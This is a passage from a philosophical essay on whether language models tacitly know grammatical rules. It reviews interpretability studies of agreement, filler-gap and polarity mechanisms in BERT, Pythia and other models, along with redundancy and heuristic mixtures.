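An α of 5 multiplies each λ by −4, which puts the altered vectors four times as far out on the opposite side as a mirror image would be. Such unusual states may activate dormant pathways. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) presents a test for this problem, in which researchers plant extra pathways in a model and check whether a successful intervention on agreement still works with those pathways switched off. Hao and Linzen showed that their directions were specific to number. Changing the vectors of words other than nouns and verbs along these directions did not make BERT worse at predicting those words, whereas changing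 them along eight random directions increased its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of about 53.

The information about number moved as BERT processed the sentence. In "the author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows whether the subject is singular. Altering the vector at that word in any layer up to the sixth made BERT choose the wrong verb almost every time. In "the author that admires the teachers is happy", "admires" also shows that the subject is singular. Altering the vectors at both words had no effect, because BERT had spread the information to other positions. By the last layer, the information was at the position of the missing verb, along directions that the researchers had to find separately. Altering it there reduced accuracy to 7.6 per cent.

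Evans's criterion allows number to move from place to place, as long as all the cases pass through a common state at some point. In BERT, they apparently do so at the verb. But Hao and Linzen tested only "is" and "are", in sentences with a relative clause, so they did not show that other verbs depend on the same state.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) extends the result to larger models. In each of six models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (32 billion), reflecting activations across a single number direction reversed the model's choice of verb form. Some prompts deliberately had ungrammatical word order, such as "There key near the boxes". When the models wrote freely, the researchers applied the reflection only where "is", "are", "was" or "were" was likely to come next. These experiments too relied on forms of "be".

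### From the subject to the verb

To find out whether agreement has one mechanism or many, researchers have to trace the steps between the subject and the verb. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) did this with circuits of features, which map the directions that affect a prediction and how those directions affect one another. The circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase, such as "to the cabinet", shared more than 85 per cent of their features. The circuit for agreement inside a relative clause, as in "the friend that the lawyers like", was more like the one for simple sentences. Finlayson and colleagues found the same division between subjects next to their verbs and subjects further away.

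The most complete account so far concerns Pythia-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found that 18 neurons and one attention head do most of the work. Ten neurons at the subject's position respond to plural nouns, the head carries the number forward, and eight neurons at the final position adjust the scores of the verbs. (Some of these eight actually favour the wrong form.)

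The researchers measured the model's preference for the correct verb form as G, the average of log[p(correct)/p(incorrect)]. They then calculated

necessity = (G − G with the circuit disabled) / G

sufficiency = (G − G with the circuit swapped) / (G − G with the subject swapped)

Disabling the circuit means fixing its activations at their averages, and swapping it means replacing its activations with those from a sentence whose subject has the opposite number. For sentences with a prepositional phrase, G was 3.48. Disabling the circuit lowered G to 0.76, so the circuit's necessity was 78 per cent. Swapping the circuit lowered G to −2.29, and swapping the subject itself lowered it to −3.48, so the circuit's sufficiency was 83 per cent.

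Yao and colleagues had found the circuit using only sentences of this type, but it worked nearly as well, and sometimes better, on others:

| Between subject and verb | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause like "that opened the door" | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause like "that the men lost" | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Various (sentences from Wikipedia) | 73% | 82% |

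The circuit also worked with new subjects and verbs, and its activations could usually be copied from one type of sentence to another. It failed when the researchers added an adverb to the end of the test phrase, and activations from simple sentences worked poorly in other types. Even so, this is the best evidence yet that agreement has a common cause across different subjects, verbs and intervening material. It is also evidence against two wholly separate mechanisms in this model, since the same head and neurons account for much of its agreement whether or not anything comes between subject and verb.

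Pythia-1b used a different circuit earlier in training. It learned agreement within the first 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, and at that stage two heads in the last layer carried the grammatical number. By step 18,000 a head two layers earlier had become the most important. Accuracy was 99.0 per cent at step 2,000 and 94.8 per cent at the end of training. Rather like two of Quine's schoolboys, the network therefore behaved in much the same way at both stages but used different internal mechanisms.

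### Matching the subject or marking the plural

Changing internal states has also provided evidence about which of two extensionally equivalent rules a network uses. Consider these rules for present-tense verbs:

- The verb takes the singular or plural form, whichever matches its subject.
- The verb is singular unless something marks its subject as plural.

For ordinary subjects, the two rules always give the same verb. But a network that uses the first rule needs a state for "singular" as well as one for "plural", and changing either should affect the verb. In a network that uses the second, only changing the plural marking should affect the verb.

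In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found evidence for the second rule in Pythia-70m, a much smaller relative of Pythia-1b. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Removing the plural features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it produce plural verbs. Singular features were less effective. They found similar results in Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.1-8b. Yao and colleagues' ten subject neurons also fit the second rule, because they respond strongly to plural nouns but treat singular nouns much like words that are not nouns. The recurrent network that Lakretz and colleagues studied instead had a separate unit for each number. Quine's question about equivalent rules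 therefore has a clear meaning for networks like Pythia, and the evidence favours the second rule.

Solinsky and Pakhomov also separate features for "plural noun" and "plural subject of the main clause" from a feature for "generate a plural verb". The twenty-one-rule grammar leads one to look for something like this last feature, a state for the verb's number that is distinct from the state for the subject's. The researchers measured the feature's effect on many pairs of verb forms, since a single pair can mislead. For example, a feature that changes the choice between "is" and "are" may have as much to do with the progressive ("is walking") as with number. But a general rule requires the feature to affect each verb to about the same degree, and an average over many verbs does not show that it does. The averages for Yao and colleagues' eight verb-selecting neurons have the same limitation.

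Some of the features were narrower than any textbook rule. One responded to plural nouns for people, such as "children", but not to plurals in general, and another affected the verb only when other words separated it from the subject. One would expect such exceptions if the network had learned some local patterns alongside a general one.

### Other kinds of agreement

English also requires agreement in "these keys" and in "the girls hurt themselves". In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models use the same units for these cases as for subject-verb agreement. For each of the 67 sets of minimal pairs in BLiMP, they found the 1 per cent of units whose activations differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They did this in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

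Different tests of subject-verb agreement shared 40 per cent of these units on average. Different kinds of agreement shared 15 to 23 per cent with one another, but only 6 to 8 per cent with other areas of grammar. Disabling the units for one set of pairs reduced accuracy on that set by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for randomly chosen units. The reduction ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma.

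This is weaker evidence of a shared cause than Yao and colleagues' experiment provides. Kumon and Yanaka object that such comparisons do not establish the units' direct effect on behaviour. The objection is too harsh for the individual sets, since disabling those units did have an effect, but it is fair for the overlap, because Kryvosheieva and colleagues did not test whether the shared units in particular were responsible. They acknowledge that their analysis is mainly correlational. They also recorded activations at the end of each sentence, after the error, so some of the units may respond to the error without helping to choose the verb. When they replaced a noun or verb with a less suitable one but kept the sentence grammatical, 13 per cent of the units that responded were also agreement units, not far below the overlap between some pairs of agreement types.

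Even if a network used some of the same components for "these keys" and "the keys are", that would not show that one rule governs both. A grammar can state once that "keys" is plural and use this fact in two separate rules. Under the mirror constraint, the two kinds of agreement would then share the state that marks the noun as plural but use separate mechanisms to select the determiner and the verb.

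### Whether the number direction is input structure

Davies argued that distributed patterns for inputs of the same kind share no property that a single mechanism could respond to. This argument does not apply to the long-range mechanism in Lakretz and colleagues' network, because one unit there represented "plural". It seems to apply to BERT and Pythia, whose vectors for plural subjects differ from word to word and are spread over hundreds of units.

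A vector's position along the number direction is the kind of property Davies required if it separates plural subjects from singular ones and later parts of the network respond to it. Pythia-1b meets both conditions along its main route. The attention head's output has 256 dimensions, and Yao and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a single direction that accounted for the head's whole effect on agreement. The direction's necessity and sufficiency were each about 71 per cent, and the remaining 255 dimensions contributed nothing. The patterns for "the keys" and "the boxes" can therefore vary in the other dimensions as much as Smolensky supposed without affecting the verb.

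The direction changes from layer to layer, so Davies could object that no single property is common to the whole process. But his condition concerns what a mechanism responds to, and a mechanism responds only to its own inputs. A computer can hold a number as a charge in memory and then as a voltage in a wire, and still add by the same rule. A search can also easily find directions that separate two groups, but Yao and colleagues tested this one on separate sentences, and the rest of the head's output had no comparable effect.

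The third step of Davies's argument, that such networks lack input structure, is therefore false of at least one trained network. But the head accounts for only about two-thirds of Pythia's agreement, and other pathways, including a second head, produce the rest. How much those pathways weaken the claim that Pythia knows the rule depends on whether tacit knowledge comes in degrees.

### Whether the rule is about subjects

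The linguist's rule refers to the subject, but the neurons that select Pythia's verb respond to whatever grammatical number the attention head passes to them. Hao and Linzen found something similar in BERT. When only the subject noun showed number, BERT kept the information at that noun until the ninth layer, as if being plural were a property of the word rather than of the sentence. This could suggest that these networks know only a simpler rule, to use a plural verb when a plural marking arrives.

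But a grammar also finds the subject in a separate part of the derivation, so the mechanism that matches the verb does not have to represent which noun is the subject, as long as it receives the right number. Whether the network's rule is about subjects therefore depends on how the network selects the noun whose number this mechanism receives.

Several results suggest that grammatical structure affects the choice of verb form. Unit 1150 followed the link between subject and verb, BERT's errors depended on where it placed the boundary of the relative clause, and Pythia-70m had a feature for plural subjects of main clauses as well as one for plural nouns. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that replacing the activation at the attractor had a very small effect on the verb throughout training, so the model in that experiment was not simply responding to any noun before the verb.

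The possibility that the head relies on word position is harder to rule out. In all four of Yao and colleagues' sentence templates, the subject is the first noun, so a head that always carried forward the number of the first noun would pass. The Wikipedia sentences are more varied, but there were only 80 of them, and English subjects often come first. Verbs inside relative clauses are not enough by themselves to rule out position, since in "the friend that the lawyers like" the subject of "like" is the nearest noun. A better test would use phrases such as "the cabinet's keys near the door", where the subject is neither the first noun nor the nearest to the verb. If the same head carried forward the number of "keys" in such phrases, and swapping its output changed the verb, neither a first-noun rule nor a nearest-noun rule could explain the result.

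## Whether one mechanism serves many constructions

The rule of agreement concerns one relation, between a verb and its subject. Linguists also propose principles that cover constructions which look different from one another. In "who did the man like?", "who" comes first, but listeners take it as the object of "like". Linguists call "who" the filler, the empty position after "like" the gap, and the link between them a filler-gap dependency. Relative clauses such as "the boy who the man liked" also contain one, as do clefts ("it was the boy that the man liked") and topicalised sentences ("the boy, the man liked"). Many theories since the 1970s, including Chomsky's, derive all these constructions by one mechanism.

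A grammar with a separate rule for each construction could allow exactly the same sentences as a grammar with a single principle, so Quine's question arises again. The mirror constraint requires someone who tacitly knows the single principle to have one mechanism that links fillers to gaps in all the constructions. Someone with a separate mechanism for each construction knows several narrower rules instead.

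### Transferring a gap between constructions

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, looked for a shared mechanism in three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used seven constructions and paired each sentence with a similar one that had no filler. Here are five of the constructions:

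| Construction | With a filler | Next word | Without a filler | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know who the man liked | (full stop) | I know that the man liked | him |
| Direct question | who did the man like | (question mark) | did the man like | him |
| Relative clause | the boy who the man liked | was | the boy and the man liked | him |
| Cleft | it was the boy that the man liked | (full stop) | it was clear that the man liked | the boy |
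| Pseudo-cleft | who the man liked | was | that the man liked | it |

The researchers ran distributed alignment search (DAS) on six constructions to find a direction that controls whether the model expects a gap. They then swapped activations along that direction in the seventh, held-out construction. In one-clause sentences, the effect on the held-out construction was significantly larger than on two controls, at every position from the filler to the verb. One control was subject-verb agreement over a similar distance. The other had no filler but the same possible next words, because a sentence can end after "ran" but needs an object after "liked". This second control was needed because a direction could succeed just by making a full stop more probable.

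Directions from common constructions tended to work in rarer ones. To measure how common each construction is, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald searched 16,622 sentences from the web and counted 504 relative clauses, 308 embedded questions, 82 direct questions, 20 clefts, 6 pseudo-clefts and 6 topicalised sentences. They suggest that common constructions occur often enough for a model to develop mechanisms for them, which it then reuses for rare ones. But directions from relative clauses, the most common construction, had little effect in the others, and directions from the others had little effect in topicalised sentences, which are among the rarest. The researchers explain both exceptions by how little these constructions resemble the others. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results, and they tested too few constructions to establish a trend.

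Transfer was also weak between short and long sentences. In "who did the nurse say that the man liked?", the filler and the gap are in different clauses. Directions learned from one-clause sentences worked at the start of such sentences, lost most of their effect at "say" and recovered by "liked". This drop is weaker evidence against a shared mechanism than it seems, because a direction learned at the verb of a one-clause sentence may encode roughly "a gap comes next", which is false after "say".

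Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, ran the same kind of search on a much smaller model, trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child encounters by the age of twelve. On direct questions, a direction learned from other direct questions had an effect of 10.6 on the log-odds measure, and one learned from topicalised sentences had an effect of 7.8. On topicalised sentences, a direction learned from other topicalised sentences had an effect of 9.8, and one learned from direct questions had an effect of 6.2. So between 60 and 75 per cent of the effect carried over from one construction to the other. More carried over from topicalisation, the rarer construction, than from questions. This is the opposite of what the frequency account predicts, though the difference disappeared with further training.

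Desai and Nair emphasise that the effect was still weak, at about 3, after 10 million words, although children are sensitive to filler-gap dependencies by about 18 months. They conclude that children need biases specific to language. This comparison is relevant to how people acquire the principle, but a network that needed far more words than a child needs could still learn one mechanism for it.

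### Three attention heads

Kumon and Yanaka patched individual attention heads and MLP blocks for all seven constructions to test whether the constructions share weights as well as a direction. They used a vocabulary of 4,275 words and varied both the fillers and the possible next words so that no single word could account for the result.

In Pythia 1B, three attention heads stood out at the verb in every construction: heads 5 and 6 in layer 7 and head 2 in layer 9 (numbering from zero). MLP blocks in the early layers process the filler, these heads carry the result to the verb, and later MLP blocks turn it into a prediction. The same heads stood out in 20 real sentences containing embedded questions. The pattern was different when the model completed "Paris is the capital of", a task that requires a similar link between distant words. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models also had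 a few heads that served all the constructions.

Kumon and Yanaka chose these heads by their effect on predictions, which is safer than choosing them by where they attend. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) forced four GPT-2 heads that usually attend from a verb to its subject to attend to another noun instead. The model's predictions still mostly fitted the real subject.

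Kumon and Yanaka also multiplied the output of the three heads by a constant and retested the model on BLiMP's minimal pairs. As the constant rose from 0.8 to 1.5, accuracy rose on most of the filler-gap tests where there was room for improvement. The gains included sentences with gaps in subject position or after a preposition, although the researchers had identified the heads using only sentences with gaps in object position. This is good evidence that the heads' role is not limited to seven sentence templates.

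Accuracy on subject-verb agreement also improved, but only where a phrase or clause separated the subject from the verb. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may track structural links between distant words in general. If so, the mechanism is broader than the filler-gap principle, and this breadth raises a problem under the mirror constraint. But one head can carry different information along different directions, and amplifying its whole output strengthens every direction. The improvement in agreement therefore does not show that the same state marks both a gap and a plural subject.

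No evidence so far suggests a mechanism for syntax as a whole. In the models that Kryvosheieva and colleagues studied, no unit was among the most responsive for all 67 of BLiMP's sets of minimal pairs. Tests of quantifiers shared few units with one another, although linguists group these tests together.

The filler-gap mechanism took longer to reach its final form in rarer constructions. For embedded questions, patching the residual stream had nearly its final effect after 4,000 training steps. For pseudo-clefts, the effect was still below its final level after 10,000. The constructions could still share a mechanism, though the delay might seem to count against this given what Evans expected about learning. The model also has to recognise that "who" at the start of a pseudo-cleft is a filler, and it could learn to recognise fillers separately in each construction, then pass the result to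 the same heads.

Kumon and Yanaka also tested DAS on sentences with entirely new vocabulary and different templates. Activation patching gave the same pattern of results, but the effects of DAS directions changed substantially, which suggests that the directions were partly fitted to features of the training sentences. Directions within single heads generalized better than directions in the residual stream. This weakens the evidence from DAS about how far each construction's mechanism extends, since a direction may fail to transfer because it was fitted to particular words. It does not undermine the case for a shared mechanism, because activation patching supports that case and involves no training.

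### "Any" and "ever"

English allows "no student has liked any films" but not "the student has liked any films". Words such as "any" and "ever" are negative polarity items, and the expression that permits them, here "no", is a licensor. Other licensors include "if", "only", superlatives and the structure of questions.

Kumon and Yanaka ran patching experiments on eight constructions of this kind and found no common mechanism. Information about the licensor reached the final word in earlier layers with "no" than in other constructions. The attention and MLP blocks that mattered most differed between conditionals and superlatives. They suggest that the model has to combine syntax with meaning, and does so differently for each licensor.

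Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about recurrent networks in *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*. Linguists call a position "downward monotone" if replacing a general term there with a more specific one preserves truth. "Mary didn't eat cookies" implies "Mary didn't eat chocolate cookies", but "Mary ate cookies" does not imply "Mary ate chocolate cookies". In 1979 William Ladusaw proposed that negative polarity items are acceptable only in downward monotone positions. Jumelet and colleagues trained a probe to detect these positions, then ranked the 50,000 words in the network's vocabulary by how similar the weights the network uses to score each word are to the probe's weights. Eleven negative polarity items had a median rank of 9, so the network apparently raises their scores using much the same information as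 the probe.

Jumelet and colleagues also retrained the network without any sentences in which one kind of licensor preceded a word like "any" or "ever". This is close to Evans's test of learning. With no examples of such words after determiners like "no", the network still preferred the licensed sentence in 89 per cent of pairs, compared with 93 per cent after ordinary training. For conditionals, accuracy fell from 80 to 65 per cent. The network must have extended something it had learned from other licensors. This may not have been Ladusaw's principle, since the experiments did not test whether the network could draw the inferences that define monotonicity.

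The two studies may disagree because the networks differ, but both could also be right about a single network. Different heads might detect "no", "if" and "only" and then write the same signal to the residual stream, where a later mechanism uses it to raise the score of "any". Patching individual heads would find differences between the constructions and could miss the common signal. Kumon and Yanaka's finding that the most important MLP blocks also differed is some evidence against a shared late step. A better test would insert a state from a sentence with "no" into a conditional and see whether it licenses "any" there.

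Even if the model uses no common step, it has failed to learn a rule only if English has a single rule for polarity items, and linguists dispute that. Frans Zwarts and Anastasia Giannakidou argued that different polarity items need different kinds of context, and that many occur where Ladusaw's condition does not hold, as "ever" does in questions. A speaker who tacitly knew a grammar of that kind would need several mechanisms. However, people who judge a position to be downward monotone are more likely to accept "any" there, which suggests that at least some of the contexts share a cause in human speakers. The result for "any" therefore counts against knowledge of Ladusaw's single rule but not against knowledge of every grammar of polarity items. Evidence for one of the other grammars would require the model to use separate mechanisms where that grammar has separate rules, which Kumon and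 Yanaka did not test.

### Transfer between languages

In August 2026, Boguraev and colleagues extended the search to four multilingual models and fifteen languages. They learned directions for subject-verb agreement, the gender of pronouns (as in "James lied because he") and object gaps, then tested each one in other languages. A direction that switches "is" to "are" in English might also switch "è" to "sono" in Italian.

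Each direction worked better for the same phenomenon in other languages than for the other phenomena or for a control with random labels. In that control, the word after "the men beside the car" might be "dog" or "run". For agreement and gaps, the directions also affected grammatical continuations that they had not been trained to produce, so they are less likely to depend on a few particular words.

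Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a related pattern in Gemma, where the units most responsive to agreement overlapped by 72 per cent for Czech and Serbo-Croatian and not at all for Tamil and Breton. The researchers in the multilingual study take the effect of similarity as evidence that the directions represent syntax and do not merely link words with their translations. But they also report that syntactically similar languages share more related words and more tokens, which could also explain the stronger transfer. The transfer to new continuations, and between languages with different scripts, is better evidence that the directions represent syntax.

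If a model uses the same weights, as well as the same direction, for agreement in English and Italian, the mechanism is broader than either language's agreement rule. The model could still know both rules, because someone who knows two languages could use one mechanism wherever the two grammars coincide.

### Whether the rule is abstract

The usual filler-gap principle makes no mention of whether the filler is animate. "I know who the man liked" and "I know what the man built" should have the same structure. Yet in the English study by Boguraev and colleagues, directions worked better when the sentences used in the search and in the test matched in animacy. Their regression for the 1.4-billion-parameter model implies these average log-odds effects:

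| Test sentences | At the filler | At the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Construction used in the search, same animacy | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| Construction used in the search, different animacy | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| New construction, same animacy | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| New construction, different animacy | 0.5 | 6.8 |

At the verb, changing the construction made little difference to the effect, but changing the filler's animacy removed almost 40 per cent of it. If the directions faithfully represent the model's mechanism, that mechanism differs more between kinds of filler than between constructions. The grammar that best matched such a model might have one rule for "who" and another for "what", each covering all seven constructions. Still, more than half the effect survived a change of both animacy and construction, so much of the same causal mechanism would underlie both rules.

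The effect may instead come from the search. In many of the animate sentences, the alternative to a gap was "him", and in the inanimate ones it was "it". Training on the animate sentences could therefore have produced a direction that partly makes "him" less probable, which would not help with "it". The sentences also differed in their fillers and verbs, and Kumon and Yanaka found that DAS directions depend on vocabulary. Patching heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 between sentences with "who" and "what" would be a better test, because it involves no training.

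A third possibility is that the model has one mechanism for gaps that also carries information about the filler. The model needs that information later because some verbs fit only some fillers. For example, people build chairs but not boys. The state at the verb could then vary with animacy while the part that signals a gap stayed the same, just as the patterns for "the keys" and "the boxes" can differ while sharing a direction for number. To support this explanation, an experimenter would have to find a direction that works equally well for both kinds of filler and show that the model normally uses it.

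A rule can be general even when its application depends on particular words. English speakers accept "I know what she looked down and saw" but are doubtful about "I know what she hates art and loves", although in both the filler "what" belongs to only one of the two verb phrases joined by "and". Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, found that the preferences of 25 models correlated with people's ratings of such sentences, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.80. In three of the models, they learned directions from ordinary questions such as "I saw what she got" and applied them to the joined phrases. The directions worked better in phrases where the model more readily accepted a gap, even after the researchers subtracted the effects of directions trained with the labels reversed. They conclude that the ordinary filler-gap mechanism also operates in these sentences and that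 the particular words block it to varying degrees. On this account, one general rule links the filler to the gap, and something else in the model that is sensitive to individual words affects whether the rule applies.

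## Redundant and partial mechanisms: is tacit knowledge a matter of degree?

Evans and Davies require a single cause for all the cases that fall under a rule, but trained networks rarely have one. Pythia-1b, for example, relies mainly but not wholly on one attention head for agreement. If tacit knowledge is all or nothing, it is unclear whether Pythia-1b has it.

A network can fail to have a single cause for each rule in different ways. Several mechanisms may do the same job, so that disabling one changes little. One mechanism may cover only some of the cases, as in the recurrent network whose two number units mattered only when subject and verb were some distance apart. Or the network may have only heuristics that each help with a few cases and together produce what looks like a general rule.

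### Backups and counterweights

The best-documented redundancy is in GPT-2 Small, which completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads contribute most to producing the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the model normally scores the right name 2.57 points above the wrong one. Disabling the three heads reduced this lead only to 2.29, because eight other heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Disabling both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

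Gong and colleagues also prove that a backup that stays idle until another component fails can look exactly like an irrelevant component in any test that examines one component at a time in the intact network. They therefore measure each head twice:

growth = effect of disabling the head after the main heads are gone − effect of disabling it in the intact network

When they ranked heads by growth, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 per cent of the time. The best standard method for scoring each head's importance in the intact network reached 67 per cent. A ranking based on which heads are active together reached 93 per cent, but disabling its top-ranked heads came less close to reproducing the effect of losing the real backups.

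Compensation also occurs in other tasks. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it recalled facts. For layers in the middle of the network, later layers made up about 70 per cent of the resulting drop in the predicted word's score. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found compensation in several families of models, but the amount varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original loss.

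Compensation need not come from a spare mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models whether statements were true, and varied the strength λ of the internal signal that carried most of the verdict. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is absent, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite verdict. A later component's contribution to the correct verdict was close to a straight line:

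contribution = own + γλ

A spare mechanism that switched on after a failure would do nothing until the signal fell below some level. A straight line means the component responds the same way at every signal level. Of the 81 components tested, 52 had a negative γ, so they supported the verdict more as the signal weakened. Many of them oppose the correct verdict in the intact network. Disabling the main signal also removes this opposition, which makes the signal look less important than it is.

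Both kinds of compensation can occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports disabling ten heads in Pythia-410M one after another. Backup heads contributed more as the experiment went on, while heads that normally suppress copied words almost stopped doing so. The distinction matters for tacit knowledge because a backup head may be a second mechanism for the same rule, whereas a head that compensates by suppressing less is not.

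Davies requires a cause that all the cases share, and two mechanisms that each serve every case are two such causes. A second mechanism is therefore mainly a problem for detection. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares it to a philosopher's example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that takes away one rock at a time finds no cause. Mueller noted that nobody had yet found exact simultaneous duplicates of this kind in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component makes a measurable difference.

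For syntax, the evidence of redundancy is less direct. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape et al., 2022) estimated how much information BERT's vectors carry about each word's depth in the sentence's syntax tree. The first half of the vector carried 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the second half carried 2.6, but the whole vector carried only 2.7, so the halves largely repeat each other. A probe might therefore read one copy while the network uses the other, and altering the probe's copy would then have no effect on the network's output.

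To avoid this, Tucker and colleagues hid random parts of the vector while training their probes, which pushed the probes to use every copy. They then took sentences such as "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall", where "was" fits one structure and "were" fits another, and altered BERT's vectors to fit one of the structures. The alterations changed BERT's choice of verb more when they were based on the new probes than on ordinary ones. In a version of BERT trained to answer questions, the new probes revealed an effect of syntax where earlier work had found none. The experiments show that BERT repeats information, but it may not have repeated mechanisms, since it could carry two copies and use only one.

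### Heuristics that add up to a rule

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Meta's Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons in the later MLP layers raise the scores of possible answers. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for the model to answer correctly.

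One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to features such as whether the first number is even. No single neuron calculates 158, but many raise its score slightly, and together they make it the most probable answer. The researchers could assign 91 per cent of the important neurons to recognisable types of heuristic.

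Disabling all the neurons for one type of heuristic reduced average accuracy on the problems it should help with by 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Accuracy did not fall further partly because the mixture is redundant, so other heuristics still favoured the right answer, and partly because coverage is partial, so some heuristics had already missed many of their own cases. Nikankin and colleagues caution that they defined the types of heuristic themselves, and that these models treat a number such as 226 as one token. A model that reads separate digits might have learned something closer to the method taught in schools.

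By Davies's criterion, Llama 3 8B does not tacitly know a general rule of subtraction, though it may know many narrow rules about ranges and even numbers. Beckmann and Queloz think such parallel mechanisms are normal in language models and don't rule out understanding. People seek a single principle partly because they cannot keep a thousand heuristics in mind, and a model has no such limit. This is a reasonable defence of understanding, but it doesn't show that a model tacitly knows a particular rule, because a model might understand subtraction in its own way without having the textbook rule.

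### Three networks with the same score

The success rate of swaps alone is not enough to tell these failures apart, as Evans's hundred-sentence language shows. The earlier test of the name state used 8,100 ordered pairs of sentences that differed in both name and predicate.

Suppose a network has memorised the ten sentences that contain "F" and handles the other ninety in the structured way. A swap fails if the base contains "F", because the network ignores the name state there. It also fails if the source contains "F", because there is no name state to copy. That leaves 90 bases, each with sources from 8 predicates and 9 names:

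90 × 8 × 9 = 6,480, or 80 per cent of 8,100

Now take a network with two full copies of the name state. Each copy gives two points to the person it stands for, and a faint trace of the word itself gives one. The network chooses the person with the most points, provided that person has at least two. For "Fa", which is about John, the points are:

| Change | John | Harry | Person chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
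| None | 5 | 0 | John |
| Remove one copy | 3 | 0 | John |
| Remove both copies | 1 | 0 | nobody |
| Swap one copy for Harry's | 3 | 2 | John |
| Swap both copies for Harry's | 1 | 4 | Harry |

Swapping both copies succeeds on all 8,100 pairs, but swapping only one succeeds on none. An experimenter who had found only one copy would therefore record zero successes, the same result as for a network that had memorised the whole list, even though this network is fully structured. Measuring how far the scores move would be more informative than counting changed answers, because swapping one copy cuts John's lead from five points to one.

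If the second copy exists only in sentences that contain "F" or "G", the score is again 80 per cent. Swapping the main copy fails for those 20 bases whichever of their 81 sources is used, so 1,620 pairs fail and the other 6,480 succeed.

A mixture of heuristics can also reach exactly this score. Imagine a network that has no state for names. It identifies a person by two clues: whether the person is among the first five or the last five on the list, and the person's place within that five. One unit usually supplies each clue. With "F" and "G", however, the network takes the half of the list from a different unit, and with "H" it takes the place from a different unit. The experimenter copies the two usual units. If the base contains "F" or "G", the swap fails when the two people are in different halves, and if it contains "H", the swap fails when their places differ:

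(20 × 9 × 5) + (10 × 9 × 8) = 900 + 720 = 1,620 failures

The networks differ in how many of the hundred sentences depend on the state that the experimenter swaps:

| Network | Successful swaps | Sentences that use the whole state | Sentences in which nothing else could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "F" memorised | 80% | 90 | 90 |
| Second copy with "F" and "G" | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| Two clues | 80% | 70 | 70 |

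The networks also differ in how they fail. Only the network that memorised "F" fails because of the predicate in the source. The network with extra copies passes every test once the experimenter swaps both copies. The network with two clues sometimes picks a person who is in neither sentence. For example, if the base is "Fa" and the source is about the seventh person on the list, the swap changes the place but not the half, so the network's answer is about the second person.

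### Strict and graded standards

On Davies's strict reading, a network whose cases only approximately share a cause does not tacitly know the rule. Saying that it does is at best approximately correct, as Smolensky thought rules were in general. However, a network that fails to match one theory may match another exactly. The network that memorised "F" matches a theory of 29 axioms: ten for the names, nine for the other predicates, and one for each of the ten memorised sentences. That theory satisfies the mirror constraint and correctly predicts which sentences would fail together after damage, so we need not say that the network has 80 per cent of the twenty-axiom theory.

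For a mixture of heuristics, this solution is much less useful. An exact theory of how Llama 3 8B subtracts would have to list thousands of neurons with their strengths and gaps, and would be hardly simpler than a description of the network itself. A graded standard could say more briefly how close the network comes to a rule, if it reported several quantities:

- Coverage is the proportion of cases under the rule in which the mechanism plays its part.
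- Specificity is the extent to which changing the mechanism leaves other behaviour alone.
- Uniqueness is the extent to which the behaviour depends on this mechanism and not on others.

The necessity score for Pythia's agreement circuit roughly measures its uniqueness, and comparing sentence types gives some idea of its coverage. Low uniqueness is compatible with tacit knowledge, because a mechanism can be a shared cause even if it has a duplicate. If coverage is low, however, that suggests the network knows a narrower rule. Averaging the two measures would hide this difference.

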